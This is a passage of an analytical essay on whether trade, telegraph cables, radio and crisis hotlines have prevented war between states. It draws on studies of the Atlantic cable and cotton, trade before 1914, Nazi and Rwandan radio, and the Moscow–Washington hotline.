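In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell made the narrower argument that a modern country could not enrich itself by conquering another. He reasoned that wealth now depended on credit and contracts that crossed borders, so an invader who confiscated property would destroy the credit that made it valuable and ruin his own banks and merchants too. If he left property alone, he would gain nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German got any Alsatian property as spoils. He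 thought Germans had gained as little from the annexation as Londoners would if the City of London annexed Hertfordshire.

Angell also pointed out that small states with little military power were often more creditworthy than large ones. Belgian 3 per cent government bonds sold at 96 and German 3 per cent bonds at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from Belgium but wanted 3.7 per cent from Germany. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and its credit may have depended partly on their armies.

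In his 1913 preface, Angell described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though many people remember him for saying that war had become impossible. In a letter of March 1913, quoted in War on the Rocks, he called a war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". The misreading began before 1914. Angell (1912), in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, opens with a speech in which Winston Churchill mocked people who had supposedly called the danger of war an illusion. Angell thought war would remain a danger as long as people believed that conquest paid, so he wanted to change public opinion.

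The outbreak of war therefore does not refute Angell's main claim. A better test is whether conquerors profited. German forces occupied the French iron-mining region of Longwy-Briey during the war and used it to their strategic advantage, which suggests that captured industry can be valuable to an army even if it does not make the conqueror's citizens richer. Even if Angell was right that war could not be profitable, that would not be enough to prevent it, because in Fearon's model states may fight despite knowing that war destroys wealth.

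### What the Atlantic cable did for cotton

There is good evidence that the telegraph increased trade. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton accounted for more than half of American exports and a third of British imports. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, so they had to guess what it would sell for on arrival. When the first lasting Atlantic cable opened in July 1866, the average age of their latest news from Liverpool fell from about ten days to about one.

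Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used newspapers from both ports to reconstruct daily prices, shipments, freight rates and the arrival of news. Her data cover 604 working days, from one year before the cable to one year after. Earlier cables had failed, and how fast ships could lay this one depended on the weather. Merchants therefore could not have known when it would start working, which makes the before-and-after comparison close to an experiment.

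Before the cable, cotton cost an average of 2.56 pence per pound more in Liverpool than in New York. Afterwards the gap averaged 1.65 pence, a fall of 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 per cent. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37 per cent, from 460 bales to 632.

Around 30 September 1865, strong demand pushed the Liverpool price up by 12 per cent in two days. The next ship to reach New York, on 2 October, brought prices from 23 September. Merchants did not learn of the rise until 9 October, when the New York price jumped and they began shipping unusually large amounts.

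The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so the recovery of cotton farming could explain some of the change. The results held when Steinwender controlled for cotton supply and transport costs. She also found that price gaps fluctuated more when bad weather delayed the mail steamers before the cable opened, and when the cable broke down afterwards. She estimates that the cable's benefit equalled 8 per cent of the value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from merchants sending cotton when Liverpool needed it most, and the rest from higher average trade.

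The study covers only cotton and does not measure conflict, but it shows how a war scare affected merchants. In May 1866, the threat of war between Austria and Prussia reduced demand for cotton so much that exporting it from New York to Liverpool was unprofitable for about four weeks. Losing business before the war began should have given merchants a reason to oppose it, but Austria and Prussia still went to war in June.

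### Trade between the future enemies

By 1913, several countries that were about to fight each other were major trading partners. In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) calculated the share of each country's foreign trade that was with each of the others. The table gives their figures for six pairs of countries that were on opposite sides in the war.

| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
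|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Britain and Austria-Hungary | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| France and Austria-Hungary | 1.1% | 2.6% |

France traded almost three times as much with Germany as with its ally Russia. Economic ties between future enemies also included strategic goods. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on coal from Silesia, and six German-owned factories made 80 per cent of Russia's chemicals.

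Austria-Hungary was much less open to trade than Germany, Britain or France. Its foreign trade equalled about 16 per cent of its national income in 1913, the second-lowest figure among sixteen European countries in one ranking. Estimates for the other three in the years before the war range from 38 to 54 per cent. Austria-Hungary had also lost much of its trade with Serbia. In 1906, in a dispute known as the "Pig War", it stopped importing Serbian livestock after Serbia had bought more from France and formed a customs union with Bulgaria. Serbia found other buyers, so by 1914 the two countries had less trade to lose by fighting.

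### Whether trade kept the peace before 1914

Gartzke and Lupu argue that 1914 is a poor example of trade failing to prevent war. They compare crises from 1871 to 1913 in two groups of states. Britain, France, Germany and Russia traded heavily with one another and settled their disputes without war. In 1893, when France sent gunboats to Bangkok to demand territory from Siam, a British client, Britain persuaded the Siamese to give way. In 1904 Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese warships and fired on them. Britain did not retaliate, although it was allied with Japan, which was then at war with Russia. The second group, the Balkan states and the Ottoman Empire, traded little with one another and fought repeatedly between 1876 and 1913.

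The Moroccan crisis of 1911 is the best evidence that economic ties caused some of this restraint. After Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, German share prices fell sharply, and German financiers called for an easing of tension. Germany backed down. But the historian L.C.F. Turner, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite, gives other reasons: the German navy was too weak to face a France backed by Britain, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had much interest in Morocco.

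Gartzke and Lupu argue that alliances explain why restraint failed in 1914. Russia had backed down over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909, and in 1912 neither Germany nor Russia was willing to fight for its partner in the Balkans. Both then wanted to show that they would not yield again. They made firmer commitments to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which gave two governments with less trade to lose more control over war and peace. Germany and Russia also expected each other to give way, partly because war would be so expensive for both. The expense may therefore have encouraged them to take larger risks, even though neither wanted a general war.

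The comparison has some problems. Gartzke and Lupu place Russia in both groups, because it traded heavily with the West but also had interests in the Balkans. Germany and Russia traded more than any other pair in their data, yet they were the first two great powers to go to war with each other in 1914. Alliances may explain this, but trade did not stop the two countries from forming them.

The two groups differed in more than trade. The decline of the Ottoman Empire left nearby territory for the Balkan states to fight over, while the Western powers' disputes were often about distant colonies, which were easier to divide. Gartzke and Lupu reply that the Western powers had serious quarrels too, notably over Alsace and Lorraine. Hostility can also reduce trade, which makes trade's effect on conflict harder to judge. In the Pig War, for example, Austria-Hungary and Serbia traded little partly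 because their relations were already bad.

Gartzke and Lupu find some support for the idea that trade restrains states in which countries joined the war after August 1914. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all traded heavily, stayed neutral, while Bulgaria, Greece, Portugal, Romania and Turkey, which were less integrated into the world economy, joined. Spain, which traded little but stayed out, is an exception. Small trading states also had strong military reasons to avoid fighting Germany or Britain, so their neutrality is only modest evidence that trade restrained them.

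### Other economic explanations of the war

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney, whose work Gartzke and Lupu build on, think trade barriers matter more for peace than the amount of trade. They found that between 1865 and 1914, states with lower barriers took part in fewer militarized disputes. Trade grew in this period because steamships and railways made transport much cheaper, even though many governments were raising tariffs. McDonald and Sweeney argue that exporters who can compete abroad tend to favour peace, while groups that depend on state protection have less reason to. Prussian landowners, for example, relied on subsidies to sell grain in western Russia, and supported a hard line when German and Russian newspapers attacked each other's countries in early 1914.

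This would explain how trade and hostility could grow together. Gartzke and Lupu object that protectionism is closely connected with what pushes states toward war, so it may be a result of rivalry rather than a separate cause of war.

Rowe (2005), in *The Tragedy of Liberalism*, blames globalisation for the war. He calls the conclusion that it pacifies international relations "not just premature" but "wrong". In standard trade theory, which Rowe uses, trade raises the earnings of whatever a country has in abundance. In much of western Europe that was labour, so trade could push up wages and make soldiers more expensive. Rowe accepts that trade restrained governments, as the liberals had hoped, but argues that this did not make Europe safer, because a state that struggles to raise an army is less able to deter an attack or reassure an ally.

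Dale Copeland argues that leaders care about the trade they expect in future rather than their current trade. Suppose that trade is worth 30 to a country while it lasts, and that losing it would cost 30 because the country's industry depends on it. If its leaders think there is a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 24 (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30), which gives them a reason to keep the peace. If current trade is the same but they think the chance is only 30 per cent, the expected value is −12 (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 30), and seizing markets or raw materials looks more attractive.

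On this theory, Germany's large trade in 1913 could have made its leaders more willing to fight if they expected rivals to cut it off. They had some reason to worry, because British planners were studying how to use naval and financial power to destroy the German economy in a war. A reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) finds it sensible that leaders worry about access to vital markets, but questions Copeland's theory and research design. The theory is also closer to the older argument than it first appears, because Cobden and Angell were concerned with future trade too, the only trade a war can destroy. Copeland mainly adds that dependence can be a motive for war when leaders expect to lose access anyway.

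In *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, Mulligan (2026) combines parts of these explanations, arguing that economic ties restrained the great powers for four decades but also gave some of them ways to put pressure on others. Britain and France used loans and trade treaties effectively, while Germany was vulnerable to financial shocks, and Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not protect their vital interests by economic means. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, leaders in the weaker position turned to military force. Germany's retreat over Morocco fits this account well, because Germany responded to French financial pressure partly by expanding its army. The retreat also fits the bargaining model, in which a state with more to lose from war than its rival must expect worse terms.

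Other writers link the war to empire and food. Branko Milanovic, in *Free Trade and War*, favours the theory of John Hobson and Vladimir Lenin, who traced imperialism to inequality at home. On this theory, rich investors needed outlets abroad, so states competed for foreign markets and for control of the places where their citizens had invested. But the historian Niall Ferguson found hardly any evidence that businessmen wanted a major European war. He also noted that if imperial rivalry led to war, Britain should have fought Russia in the 1870s or 1880s, or France in the 1880s or 1890s, but it did not. Milanovic also discusses Avner Offer's explanation, in which the repeal of the Corn Laws let in cheap foreign grain and left Britain dependent on food that came by sea. This dependence gave Britain a strong reason to keep the large navy that Cobden had hoped free trade would make unnecessary.

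### How much one war can decide

These explanations make different predictions, which historians could check in government papers. If Copeland is right about Germany, its leaders feared losing markets more in July 1914 than in 1911 or 1912, when they held back. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, leaders worried more about their allies' trust than about future trade. Mulligan's account holds only if decisions to arm followed economic setbacks, and Rowe's only if governments found soldiers harder to recruit or pay for as trade grew. Historians could test McDonald and Sweeney's explanation by looking for tariff changes with purely domestic causes and checking whether disputes followed.

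Even good records might not settle the question. A new Russian tariff on German grain, for example, would count as protectionism, make Germans more pessimistic about future trade, and expose an economic weakness, so it could support three of the explanations at once. Records that don't mention economic motives are also hard to interpret because, as Gartzke and Lupu point out, leaders who hold back for economic reasons may describe their decision as prudence or diplomacy, or may avoid the crisis altogether.

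We also cannot tell from the date of the war how much trade reduced the risk. If the annual chance of a war between Europe's great powers was 4 per cent without trade and 2 per cent with it, trade would have cut the chance of at least one such war in the 43 years from 1871 to 1914 from about 83 per cent to 58 per cent. War would still have been more likely than not. On the same assumptions, Europe would have had about a 17 per cent chance of 43 years of peace even without trade, so the long peace before 1914 does not prove Cobden right either. The war rules out the strong claim that heavy trade makes war impossible, but measuring a smaller effect requires data on many more pairs of states, which statistical studies of the period since 1945 have tried to provide.

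## Radio between the two world wars and after

Less than two years before the First World War, Guglielmo Marconi, who had made wireless telegraphy work over long distances, predicted that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". In the original interview, which Narodny (1912) published as *Marconi's Plans for the World*, Marconi was mostly talking about energy, but writers often treat the prediction as a claim about communication. Logan, for example, replies in *Marconi Hoped the Wireless Telegraph Would Make War 'Ridiculous,' Was Adorable* that long-range communication also helped people to pick fights and make secret plans.

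Marconi expected that within two generations wireless would carry power, heat and light, and would fertilise fields. New York State could transmit the energy of Niagara Falls through the air and sell its surplus to neighbouring states. Governments would own the major sources of power, the large private corporations would disappear, and people would be free of many economic burdens. His remark about war comes at the end of this forecast. He did not explain it, but he seems to have meant that people with plenty of energy would have little reason to fight. That is closer to Cobden's hopes for trade than to Field's hopes for the telegraph. Nobody built such a system, so the wars since 1912 do not test his prediction.

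Radio waves spread in all directions, which Marconi saw as a nuisance because anyone who put up a receiver might take power without paying. He planned to prevent this with tuning and meters. When regular broadcasting began in the early 1920s, broadcasters relied on this spread to reach a mass audience.

Broadcasting also made radio politically different from the telegraph. A telegram travelled between offices, where a government could read it, delay it or refuse to deliver it. A broadcast went straight to every household in range that owned a set, including those in the next country. The government there could jam the broadcast by transmitting noise on the same frequency, or punish people for listening, as Nazi Germany did, but there was no office where it could stop the message. A state could now speak to a rival's people without the rival's permission, either to win their sympathy or to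 turn them against their leaders.

### The 1936 convention on broadcasting

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, tried to encourage the first use and forbid the second. On 23 September 1936, its conference in Geneva agreed on the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937), which 28 states signed.

Each government promised to stop any broadcast from its territory that incited people to threaten another member's security or internal order, and to make sure its stations did not incite war against another member. It also had to stop statements that would harm international understanding and that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. Stations had to correct honest mistakes quickly and check their news about foreign relations, especially in a crisis. If another member asked, a government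 would supply material about its country's way of life and foreign relations for broadcast abroad.

Governments would carry out these duties by instructing state broadcasters and writing conditions into the charters and licences of other broadcasters. If diplomats could not settle a complaint, it would go to arbitration or an international court. The treaty set no penalty for breaking the rules, and a member could leave with a year's notice.

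Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, but Germany, Japan and the United States did not. Italy took a prominent part in the conference until its delegation withdrew the day before the signing, according to British Official Wireless, in *Influence of Radio*. The United Nations' status list for the treaty shows that some signatories attached conditions. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right to jam improper foreign broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right, if the treaty's procedure was too slow, to use "all possible means" against propaganda that threatened order at home. The Soviet Union added that the treaty should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations, according to a League of Nations addendum published that October.

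The convention came into force on 2 April 1938. Two days earlier, the British prime minister told Parliament that six signatories had ratified it and two other countries had joined (Hansard, 1938). By September 1939 the convention had about twenty members, not counting colonies, but the Soviet Union had still not ratified it.

When war came, the convention did not apply to the most dangerous broadcasts, because its members had duties only to one another. Britain and France had promised not to incite war against each other, which neither was likely to do, but Germany had made no such promise. On the night before Germany invaded Poland, SS men posing as Poles seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz and broadcast a short message in Polish, so that German propaganda could report a Polish attack. The convention is an extreme case of the selection problem, because the governments that accepted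 limits on hostile broadcasting were mostly those with little reason to broadcast hostility to one another. Peace among them would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty worked.

Interest in the convention revived in the 1980s, mainly among communist governments. The Soviet Union finally ratified it, while declaring that it could take "any measures" to protect its interests, and Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary followed in 1984. Between 1982 and 1985, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said its new broadcasting law was incompatible with the treaty. The ban on incitement against a member's internal order covered true statements as well as false ones, which may have appealed to governments that wanted to keep out foreign news. A government also had to be able to control what its own stations broadcast before it could make promises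 about it to other states.

### German radio before and after January 1933

Germany provides the best evidence of what happened when control of a radio network changed hands. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio. Historians have disagreed about his claim ever since.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. Before 1929, German radio mostly carried music, lectures and other non-political programmes. From 1929 the elected governments used it to defend themselves and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. Hitler had never been on the air before, but he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the election that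 March.

Adena and colleagues used the position and power of each transmitter to estimate how well the signal reached each of 958 districts. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote where reception was good with changes where it was poor. Broadcasters placed transmitters to reach as many people as possible rather than at random, which could bias the comparison. Following the same districts from one election to the next deals with part of this problem. Radio also had no apparent effect on votes held before the stations turned to politics, as one would expect if the programmes themselves influenced voters.

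Radio reduced support for the Nazis while Germany's elected governments controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. After the Nazis took control of the stations, radio raised their share of the vote in March 1933 from an estimated 41.0 per cent to 43.9 per cent.

These figures contradict Goebbels's account of how his party came to power. Radio hurt the Nazis for most of their rise, and Hitler was already chancellor when they gained control of the stations. Even in March 1933 the gain from radio was modest, and it came while the government was arresting Communist leaders and its supporters were attacking opponents' meetings. Radio helped the Nazis more once they were in office. In 1933 more people joined the party in places with better reception. Later in the decade, people in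 these places also sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews from there, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them.

Nazi broadcasts were most effective in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues identified partly by whether their inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns where antisemitism had historically been low, exposure to Nazi radio reduced both the letters and the deportations. This reversal would be hard to explain if the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without punishment, so the broadcasts must have changed some listeners' minds, and not always in the direction the government wanted.

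All of this evidence is about politics inside Germany. Radio helped strengthen a government that later started a war, but the study does not measure whether listeners became more willing to fight other countries, or whether that would have affected Hitler's decisions.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

*Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) is more relevant to conflict between states because it examines people who listened to a neighbouring country's radio. Croatia and Serbia were on opposite sides in a war from 1991 to 1995 that caused about 20,000 casualties, mostly civilians. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and its signal reached some Croatian villages near the border. The two languages are about as similar as British and American English, so Croats could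 easily understand the broadcasts.

Croatian villages that could receive Serbian public radio showed more hostility to Serbs than those that could not, contrary to the idea that contact between peoples reduces prejudice. The researchers drove to 139 villages with a portable receiver and found that 16 could pick up at least one of the Serbian public stations. Good reception had little to do with a village's population, its distance from the border or its experience of the war. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties did 2.3 percentage points better in villages with Serbian radio, in a region where their average share was about 7 per cent. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the village centre, such as a rhyming Croatian slogan that called for hanging Serbs from willow trees.

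Only 16 villages had reception, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and the researchers measured reception two to three years after the election. But the effect on voting also appeared in a larger sample of 417 villages, for which they calculated signal strength from maps of the transmitters. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect, so it is less likely that villages with good reception were more nationalistic for some other reason.

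The researchers also ran an experiment with 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that suffered badly in the war. One group heard excerpts from Croatian radio, a second heard Croatian radio mixed with Serbian public radio, and a third heard it mixed with B92, a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats. Both groups that heard Serbian stations became more hostile to Serbs than the first group, and the increase was larger for public radio. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that most of the effect came from nationalist content. Since B92 also increased hostility, some of the effect probably came from simply being reminded of a former enemy.

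According to Croatian media experts, many of the villagers tuned in partly to hear singers from Yugoslav times and heard the political programmes incidentally. The Serbian government was apparently not trying to provoke them, since the vast majority of listeners were Serbs in Serbia, and transmitters meant for Croats would have been closer to the border.

A government that uses nationalism to win support at home may therefore make foreigners more hostile without intending to. Social media has since made this risk more widespread. The broadcasts gave Croats information about their neighbour that diplomats might have softened, and some of it may have been accurate, since there was a real strand of Serbian nationalism behind it. Learning more about another state improves relations only if the information is reassuring, as was also the case with the intercepted telegrams of 1867 and 1917.

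### Broadcasts that increased and reduced violence

Most research measuring radio's effect on killing concerns violence within states. The best-known case is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which extremists from the Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers.

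Rwanda is so hilly that one village may have good radio reception while the next has almost none. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared reception in each village with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there, about 509,000 in all. He attributes the participation of roughly 51,000 of them, or 10 per cent, to the radio station RTLM. He estimates that RTLM added 6,000 members of organised militias in villages that could hear it and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described how local leaders heard the broadcasts and then recruited people face to face.

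Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence, so having a working radio was not enough to make people take part. But Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM, not whether they listened. The German study had subscription records to link reception to listening, and the Croatian one had a survey. In the median Rwandan village, the signal covered only a tenth of the area. Danning also tested whether reception helped to predict violence in villages left out of the calculation, and found that it did not. A real but small cause can easily fail that test, because many other things affect how many people take part in a massacre. Danning's results are still a good reason to treat the 10 per cent as a rough estimate, especially since a clear effect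 has been hard to find in most other studies.

Radio has also reduced violence. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group that began in Uganda and spread to neighbouring countries in central Africa. Local stations broadcast messages urging its fighters to desert and come home. In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) collected data on these broadcasts and, like Yanagizawa-Drott, used hills and other terrain to separate their effect from other influences. Where the messages reached more people, more fighters deserted, and deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces all fell.

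However, a working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio* reports that the LRA looted more to survive as it lost fighters. According to the American Economic Association, which publishes the study, higher cotton prices made the broadcasts more effective and higher peanut prices made them less effective, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

Although the LRA crossed borders, the conflict was between governments and an armed group. The messages worked by drawing individual fighters away from their commanders, not by helping the two sides reach a settlement. A state could use the same method against an enemy army, but mostly after a war had begun, so the method would be more likely to shorten a war than to prevent one.

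### Who controls the stations

In all these cases, radio's effect depended on what the people who controlled the stations chose to broadcast. German radio held the Nazis back under one government and helped them under the next, although the transmitters and most of the listeners were the same. In central Africa, radio led some people to join in killing and others to leave an armed group. Those who predicted that radio would bring peace therefore needed to foresee who would run the stations as well as how far the signal would reach. In the 1930s, the governments most likely to start a war also had firm control of their broadcasters.

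Controlling a station did not guarantee the result, because the effect also depended on the audience. Nazi propaganda failed in some German towns, and Serbian radio had an effect in Croatia that its managers probably had not planned. Friendly broadcasts are therefore harder to use to prevent a war, since even a government that wants better relations cannot be sure how another country's public will react. In the Vukovar experiment, the more neutral of the two Serbian stations still increased hostility.

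None of these studies measures radio's effect on disputes between states. DellaVigna and colleagues describe theirs as the first to consider cross-border media as a possible cause of conflict, but they measured votes, graffiti and attitudes. More votes for nationalists might make a government less willing to compromise, but the extreme nationalists won only one seat in the 2007 Croatian parliament, and Croatia and Serbia did not go back to war. Danning mentions a study of Italy late in the Second World War, in which changes in BBC reception caused by sunspots were correlated with changes in resistance activity. That study is about how people behaved during a war that had already started.

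This research is convincing because it compares villages where hills make radio reception better or worse. But all the villages in a country share one foreign policy, so comparing them cannot show whether radio made their government more likely to go to war. Researchers would need to compare pairs of states, as Cho did for the telegraph, and find pairs in which one public could hear the other's stations for reasons unrelated to politics. This is especially difficult because of language. Foreign radio had an effect in Croatia only when people understood it, and neighbours that share a language have often belonged to the same state and may already have fought over how to divide it.

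## The Moscow–Washington hotline and reconnaissance satellites

The Moscow–Washington hotline is a rare case of two rivals building a communication link specifically to avoid war. The United States and the Soviet Union built reconnaissance satellites to spy, but later found they could also use them to check each other's promises. In bargaining theory, it matters that a satellite photographs what a rival has done, while a hotline carries only what the rival chooses to say.

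### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and then bargained with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, mostly by diplomatic telegram. An official message typically took six hours to deliver. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

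On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode his letter of about 3,000 words. Before Kennedy answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a tougher letter that also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Soviet intentions from the two contradictory letters, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and secretly agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev announced his acceptance on the radio, partly to save time.

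A faster link would not have resolved the difference between the two letters, because Khrushchev had increased his demands. It could have been more useful for explaining incidents that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace in the far north. Each leader had good reason to tell the other quickly that he had not ordered the incident, and the other had good reason to listen.

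### What the 1963 agreement installed

Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, proposed a direct link in 1958, but negotiations made little progress until after the Cuban missile crisis. On 20 June, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva to establish the link, which opened on 30 August.

The hotline agreement provided for teleprinters, which typed out messages sent over a telegraph wire, rather than the red telephone shown in films. The wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each leader would write in his own language, so the Soviet Union supplied Washington with four sets of Russian-language equipment and the United States supplied Moscow with four English-language sets. Each government sent the tapes carrying the keys for encoding its messages through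 its embassy in the other's capital. Operators used each key only once, which kept the messages secret without either side revealing its more sensitive codes. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each accidentally cut the cable.

The hotline's negotiators chose text because they feared that a telephone call would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. The hotline sped up delivery but still gave leaders time to think about their words. The original agreement said only that the hotline was for emergencies. In 1971 the two governments agreed on some specific uses, such as giving notice of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

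### The hotline in 1967

Leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, which Israel fought against Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while the United States was sympathetic to Israel. Simon and Simon found that the line was not used in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. In those weeks, Egypt expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. On 28 May, President Lyndon Johnson suggested through ordinary channels to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they act in parallel, but he received no answer.

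Kosygin sent his first hotline message on 5 June, hours after the fighting began. He expressed a general wish for peace but suggested no concrete steps. Because the message mentioned only Israel and Egypt when Syria and Jordan were already fighting too, Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war to gain time. They admit that no one can confidently establish Soviet intentions from the surviving records.

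Over six days the two leaders exchanged 19 messages. The line worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin why American aircraft were flying toward the ship, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Both leaders wanted to avoid a clash, and neither had anything to gain by lying.

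Another exchange worked because the Soviets could check what Johnson told them. Egypt had claimed that American planes joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the claim. Johnson replied that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. The Soviet government checked with its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed that American planes had not taken part, and the newspapers stopped repeating the claim. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept denying the claim.

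On 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn that the Soviet Union would take all necessary steps, "including military", unless Israel stopped within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, but he made no threats in his replies and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and Israel stopped once it held the Golan Heights. Fearon would expect a rival to take the fleet's movement seriously, while the messages kept open a way to settle the dispute. The line was useful that morning, but Johnson's restraint and Israel's decision to stop mattered more.

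The exchange also moved faster than other sources of information. A KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official about how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but they met for lunch too late to influence either government. On 6 June the Soviet government had been slower than the hotline. Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the leadership had apparently agreed on it, and new instructions were slow to reach the Soviet diplomats negotiating the ceasefire at the United Nations.

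### The hotline in 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. After the Security Council called for a ceasefire, Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline on 23 October. His message arrived at 12.36 p.m., according to a note on the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). Nixon replied 34 minutes later that, as he understood it, the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. The hotline let the two leaders exchange messages quickly, but they disagreed about the facts.

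The next day Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and threatened to consider acting alone if Nixon refused. The US State Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* calls this a hotline message, but Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, recalled that the Soviet ambassador read it to him over the telephone. The United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert, and the crisis had eased by the end of 25 October. That day Brezhnev sent another letter through his ambassador, who recorded it in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973), still insisting that Israel had not stopped firing.

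Nixon later used the hotline to promise Brezhnev that he would ask Israel about letting food and medical supplies reach the Egyptian army (*Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). As in 1967, each superpower had influence over one side, and neither wanted its ally to drag it into a larger war. That shared interest gave them a reason to keep talking, by hotline or otherwise.

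### Why governments leave crisis lines unanswered

Miller lists more than a dozen other crisis lines that governments have since set up between their leaders or armed forces. During the Syrian civil war, American and Russian officers used one to prevent collisions between their aircraft, which neither government wanted. But Russia cut off that line in April 2017 in response to an American missile strike on Syria. North and South Korea have used theirs for routine daily contact, with interruptions during periods of tension. India and Pakistan have seldom used their military line, even in crises.

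The United States has had particular trouble reaching China. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours telephoning Chinese officials who did not answer. The two countries had agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998, and added a military line about ten years later. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon requested a secure call between the two defence chiefs. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

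China may have a strategic reason for not answering. American ships and aircraft patrol near its coast, and the risk of a collision turning into a war gives the United States a reason to keep them farther away. A dependable line would reduce that risk and might encourage closer patrols. Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. Or officials may simply be afraid to say anything before senior leaders have agreed on a position, or a government may refuse a call just to show anger.

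A crisis line therefore helps only when both governments care more about containing an accident than about any advantage they gain from the other's uncertainty. This also makes its effect hard to measure, because two governments that keep talking in a crisis are probably already trying to avoid war and might have avoided it without the line. Miller also describes Kissinger using the hotline to put pressure on Moscow during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and President Jimmy Carter doing the same after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

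### What a satellite can see

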